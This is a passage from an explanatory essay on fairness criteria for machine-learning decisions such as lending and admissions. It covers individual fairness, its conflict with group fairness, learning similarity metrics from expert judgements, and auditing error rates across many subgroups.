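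A distance also doesn't show which of two people is better qualified, so if two applicants are far enough apart, the lender may approve the one likely to default and refuse the one likely to repay. Matthew Joseph and colleagues proposed a different individual rule in 2016 to prevent this. It forbids a decision maker from ever favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that their framework assumes quality is easy to observe without error. Fleisher adds that oppression affects who gets the chance to acquire merit, so a rule based on merit is likely to reproduce existing bias.

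Dwork and colleagues describe a harm to a whole group that their condition doesn't prevent. Suppose that 100 of a lender's 1,000 potential customers belong to a minority, and that the metric, which reflects credit scores, divides people into two clusters that are far apart. The lower cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the other 900 people. If the lender shows everyone in this cluster an advertisement designed to drive them away, it loses 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else, but still meets the condition because it has treated similar people identically. Comparing the two groups would reveal the disparity.

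How much the condition protects people depends on the metric. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that people can manipulate individual fairness when the task is to predict scores, and argues that it is very weak for some choices of features and metric. At the extreme, a metric that puts every pair of people at a distance of 1 allows any decisions.

A metric can also contain the bias it is supposed to prevent. Fleisher compares two universities that use race to predict which applicants will succeed. The first trains a system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. Its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and those applicants had less access to preparation.

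For each university, someone could write down a metric that makes the system individually fair. Most people would see a large moral difference between the two, but they have to make that judgement before they can choose the metric, so it can't come from the metric. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness, although it may still be a useful tool. We need the same kind of judgement to tell apart the ancestry and wealth stories, which can't be distinguished by any test of error rates.

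*Measurement and Fairness* calls similarity between people "an essentially contested construct", meaning that people hold different theories of it and the right one depends on context. Fleisher goes further and argues that some moral values have no common scale, so no single number can express how alike two applicants are when several such values bear on a decision.

### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

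Researchers often treat group and individual fairness as conflicting goals. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review methods that try to achieve some of each, and describe the two as formally incompatible under standard definitions. They argue that when predictions differ between groups, a lender can make them independent of group only by adjusting them differently in each group, so two people who started with the same prediction end up with different ones. If the metric ignores group membership, those two people may have been at distance zero.

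That argument concerns demographic parity. Equalised odds is slightly easier to reconcile with individual fairness. The credit bureau described earlier issues only two scores in each group, 0.857 and 0.273 in group A and 0.727 and 0.143 in group B. If the distance between two people is the difference in their scores, a lender could give everyone with their group's higher score a 45% chance of a loan and refuse everyone else. No pair would break the limit, because even the closest higher and lower scores are 0.454 apart. Equalised odds would hold too, with a true positive rate of 36% and a false positive rate of 9% in both groups. But the lender would turn away more than half of its best applicants, and the example works only because the bureau designed its scores to equalise error rates.

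With more detailed scores, meeting one requirement usually doesn't mean meeting the other. Suppose the lender has calibrated scores and approves each applicant with probability equal to their score. This is individually fair under the same metric. But each group's true positive rate is then the average score of its repayers, and its false positive rate is the average score of its defaulters. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that these rates can't both be equal across groups with different base rates unless the scores predict repayment perfectly.

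Dwork and colleagues worked out how far two groups' approval rates can differ under individual fairness. The gap can be no larger than the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by matching members of one group with members of the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair classifier reaches this limit.

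In the lending example, if group B's scores are lower than group A's throughout the distribution, the smallest average distance is the difference in base rates, 0.2. An individually fair lender's approval rates can therefore differ by up to 20 percentage points. Eva shows in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that the Lipschitz condition is closely related to base rate tracking, a group criterion that roughly requires differences between groups' average scores to reflect differences in their base rates. The condition can therefore have much the same effect as a group criterion, even though it applies to pairs of people.

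When the groups are far apart, treating everyone alike may be the only way to satisfy both individual fairness and demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues suggest relaxing individual fairness between groups but keeping it within them. The lender matches each member of the minority with members of the majority, keeping the distances as short as possible and using every member of the majority equally. It then gives each minority applicant the average treatment of their matches. Approval rates are nearly equal, and the close matching prevents the lender from achieving this by choosing the wrong members of the minority. On average, the difference in treatment between people in different groups exceeds the limit set by individual fairness by no more than the average distance between matches.

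Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict lies in the choice of measures and not in the principles behind them. Imagine a bank whose records show that women were less likely than men to repay. It might discover that its clerks gave men more leeway over late payments, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable costs. If the bank considers those differences unjust, it can reweight its records to make the groups' results more equal, or it can build a metric that discounts women's late payments. If it finds no injustice, it can compare people on their unadjusted records or require calibration within groups. Binns pairs the measures like this:

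| Assumption about the difference between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It results from personal choices | Metric based on unadjusted features | Calibration within groups |
| It results from unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

The usual examples of conflict compare the unadjusted metric with demographic parity, which is in a different row of the table. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse payment record could object to either measure in the bottom row. According to Binns, his real objection is to the assumption that the records understate how reliable women are.

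Some people defend individual fairness by arguing that everyone deserves to have their case judged on its merits. Binns replies that an individually fair classifier still generalises from groups, though very small ones. It gives everyone with the same features the same result, based on how earlier people with those features behaved. Judging a case on its own requires someone who can consider facts that the data leave out. Binns suggests that anyone who cares about this should ask whether to use machine learning for the decision at all.

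Binns is persuasive about principles, but two measures from the same row can still give different results. Suppose a university treats a test score of 1500 in a disadvantaged group as equivalent to 1600 in the other group. Admission rates will be equal only if this 100-point adjustment accounts for the whole difference between the groups. The incompatibility that Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe also remains for any fixed metric that ignores group. Binns removes the conflict by changing the metric, and therefore who counts as similar.

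Equalised odds doesn't fit neatly into either row. Binns groups equal error rates with the assumption of unjust structures, while Wachter and colleagues criticised them for taking recorded outcomes as given. Both descriptions are partly right, because equalised odds takes the recorded difference in repayment as given but prevents group B's repayers from being disadvantaged for being harder to identify.

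### Learning a metric from people's judgements

Dwork and colleagues proposed building on existing metrics, such as credit scores, and paying experts to judge how similar further pairs of people are. They thought machine learning could make many of the comparisons within a group, but that comparisons across groups might need human insight. They left open how many questions the experts would have to answer.

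Some later methods sort people into clusters by their recorded features and treat those in the same cluster as similar, without asking anyone to judge similarity. A new applicant is then easy to place, but the methods assume that the recorded features are the right basis for comparison.

Most of the others look for a Mahalanobis distance, a kind of weighted distance between two people's features. Its formula is

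d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where K is a table of weights. If K gives payment history a large weight and surname none, two people with the same history and different surnames are at distance zero. Learning the metric then means learning K, which applies to new applicants as well as old ones. Olson and colleagues summarise what four earlier methods need:

| Method | What people have to supply | Result |
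|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues, 2018 | Judgements about which decisions are unfair | Fairer decisions over time, assuming a Mahalanobis distance |
| Jung and colleagues, 2019 | Judgements that one person deserves better treatment than another | A classifier that respects the judgements, without a metric |
| Ilvento, 2020 | Error-free answers about which of two people is closer to a third, and a few numerical distances | A metric |
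| Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020 | Examples of people who should count as similar | A Mahalanobis distance |

Numerical distances are hard to supply, because few people could say whether two loan applicants are 0.2 or 0.3 apart. It is easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third. Olson and colleagues use only questions of this second kind, and they allow for mistakes. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which the chance that an expert judges person i to be closer to j than to k is

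exp(d²(i, k)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the squared distance is 1 to j and 3 to k, the expert picks j 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to pick either. The method first makes a rough estimate of all the distances from the answers, works out a starting value for K, and then adjusts K in small steps to make the observed answers more likely. It needs the rough estimate because the adjustment might not work well from a poor starting point.

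They prove that with n people and T steps, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n. In experiments, the estimates approached the true metric, and classifiers trained to be fair under the estimated metric were about as fair under the true one.

The proof assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions. With 100 people, there are 970,200 ways to choose a person and an ordered pair to compare with them, so experts would have to answer about 9,700 questions even if the share were only 1%. The method also assumes that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance that depends on only a few combinations of features.

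Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, make no assumption about the form of the metric. Experts give numerical distances for a random sample of pairs of people, and their answers only have to be right on average. A sample can't guarantee fairness for every pair, so Kim and colleagues require a weaker condition called metric multifairness. They choose many sets of pairs, one of which might contain every pair in which both people have steady jobs and no missed payments. Within each set, the average difference in the classifier's scores may not exceed the average distance by more than a small tolerance.

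This still protects many individuals. Suppose the average distance between pairs in a set is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.04. Their scores differ by at most 0.05 on average, so at least three-quarters of the pairs have scores within 0.2 of each other (on the method's scale from −1 to 1). The lender doesn't need to know in advance which sets contain similar people.

The number of expert answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million only about doubles it. But every set must make up a reasonable share of the sampled pairs, and the computing time can grow in proportion to the number of sets. Coarse sets give little protection. If the only comparison is between group A and group B as a whole, and group A has better credit on average, the lender could treat everyone in group A better than everyone in group B, including those in group B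 who are better risks.

All methods that rely on human judgement can pick up human prejudice. Fleisher points out that averaging many answers removes random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose experts overstate the distance between members of different groups by 0.1 on average, and their individual answers vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging 100 independent answers cuts the standard deviation to 0.02, but the shared error stays at 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model also allows for random mistakes but doesn't correct for shared ones. Fleisher recommends checking any learned metric with group criteria, because some biases are visible only in aggregate.

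An auditor who has a metric can test a classifier against it. In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) alter real records in ways that the metric treats as minor, looking for changes that make the classifier's predictions worse. For each record, they divide the classifier's loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) after the change by its loss before. The classifier fails if the average ratio is above 1.25 by more than sampling error could explain. They took this threshold from the four-fifths rule in American employment law, inverting 4/5 to get 1.25. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the search may miss the worst changes. The auditor also still has to choose the metric or learn it from data.

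Individual fairness is rarely used in practice because it lacks agreed metrics. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that organisations use it much less than group measures, which they can calculate directly from predictions, outcomes and group membership.

### Equal error rates across many subgroups

Another approach needs no metric and protects many more groups than the usual two or three. It addresses a problem that Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate with a classifier that approves only black men and white women. Suppose 400 people apply for loans, 100 from each combination of race and sex, and half of each hundred would repay:

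| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Black women | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| White men | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| White women | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| All black applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| All white applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| All men | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The classifier satisfies equalised odds by race and by sex, because every rate in the last four rows is 50%, yet no black woman can get a loan. A lender could arrange this deliberately, but Kearns and colleagues found milder versions in classifiers that standard methods had produced from real data.

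They require nearly equal error rates across every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from people's protected attributes. They can't include every possible subgroup, because one subgroup would consist of exactly the people the classifier gets wrong, and every imperfect classifier would fail. If each person were a group of one, the requirement would resemble the merit-based rule of Joseph and colleagues, which needs strong assumptions about how people's features relate to their true outcomes.

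For false positives, the condition on each subgroup is

(share of all people who are in the subgroup and have a negative outcome) × (gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance. Black women who would default make up an eighth of the 400 applicants, and their false positive rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.0625. Multiplying by the share stops tiny groups from failing the test by chance, but it also leaves them with little protection. If γ is 0.005, a subgroup whose defaulters make up 10% of all applicants can have a gap of at most 5 points. A subgroup whose defaulters make up 1% can have a gap of 50.

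Kearns and colleagues calculate that eighteen yes-or-no attributes can define 262,144 subgroups. The data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computation. Checking each subgroup in turn soon becomes impractical. The auditor can instead take the people who would default and try to predict from their protected attributes which of them the lender approved. Any rule that predicts this better than chance describes a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate.

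Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a subgroup is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a well-known learning problem that is intractable in the worst case even for simple rules. An auditor therefore can't expect a fast method that always finds a violation when there is one. However, the equivalence also lets an auditor use ordinary learning algorithms for the search, and these often do well on problems that are hard in theory.

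To train a fair classifier, they extend the two-player game that Agarwal and colleagues used for a few groups. In each round, the player who sets the penalties must also search for the subgroup that the classifiers chosen so far have treated most unequally.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested this on four datasets, covering violent crime in American communities, bar exam results, students' grades and income. They used between 3 and 18 protected attributes and equalised false positive rates. The method usually converged on a solution, and it made error rates much more equal across subgroups with a mild loss of accuracy. Classifiers trained to equalise rates only for each attribute separately often still had large gaps between subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

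These results come from the training data. The datasets were small, ranging from 396 to 2,053 records, so the gaps could be considerably wider for new people. The search for the worst subgroup also used simple linear regression, which can miss a violation.

Other researchers have applied the idea to different criteria. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated in every subgroup of a large collection, and metric multifairness requires similar subgroups to be treated similarly.

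Subgroup fairness still concerns averages, so the lender that tosses a coin for a quarter of group B's applicants could pass the test for every combination of race, sex and age, as long as the coin tosses and its other mistakes were spread evenly across those combinations. An applicant who lost a toss would have a complaint under individual fairness only if the metric placed them close to someone who had a better chance.
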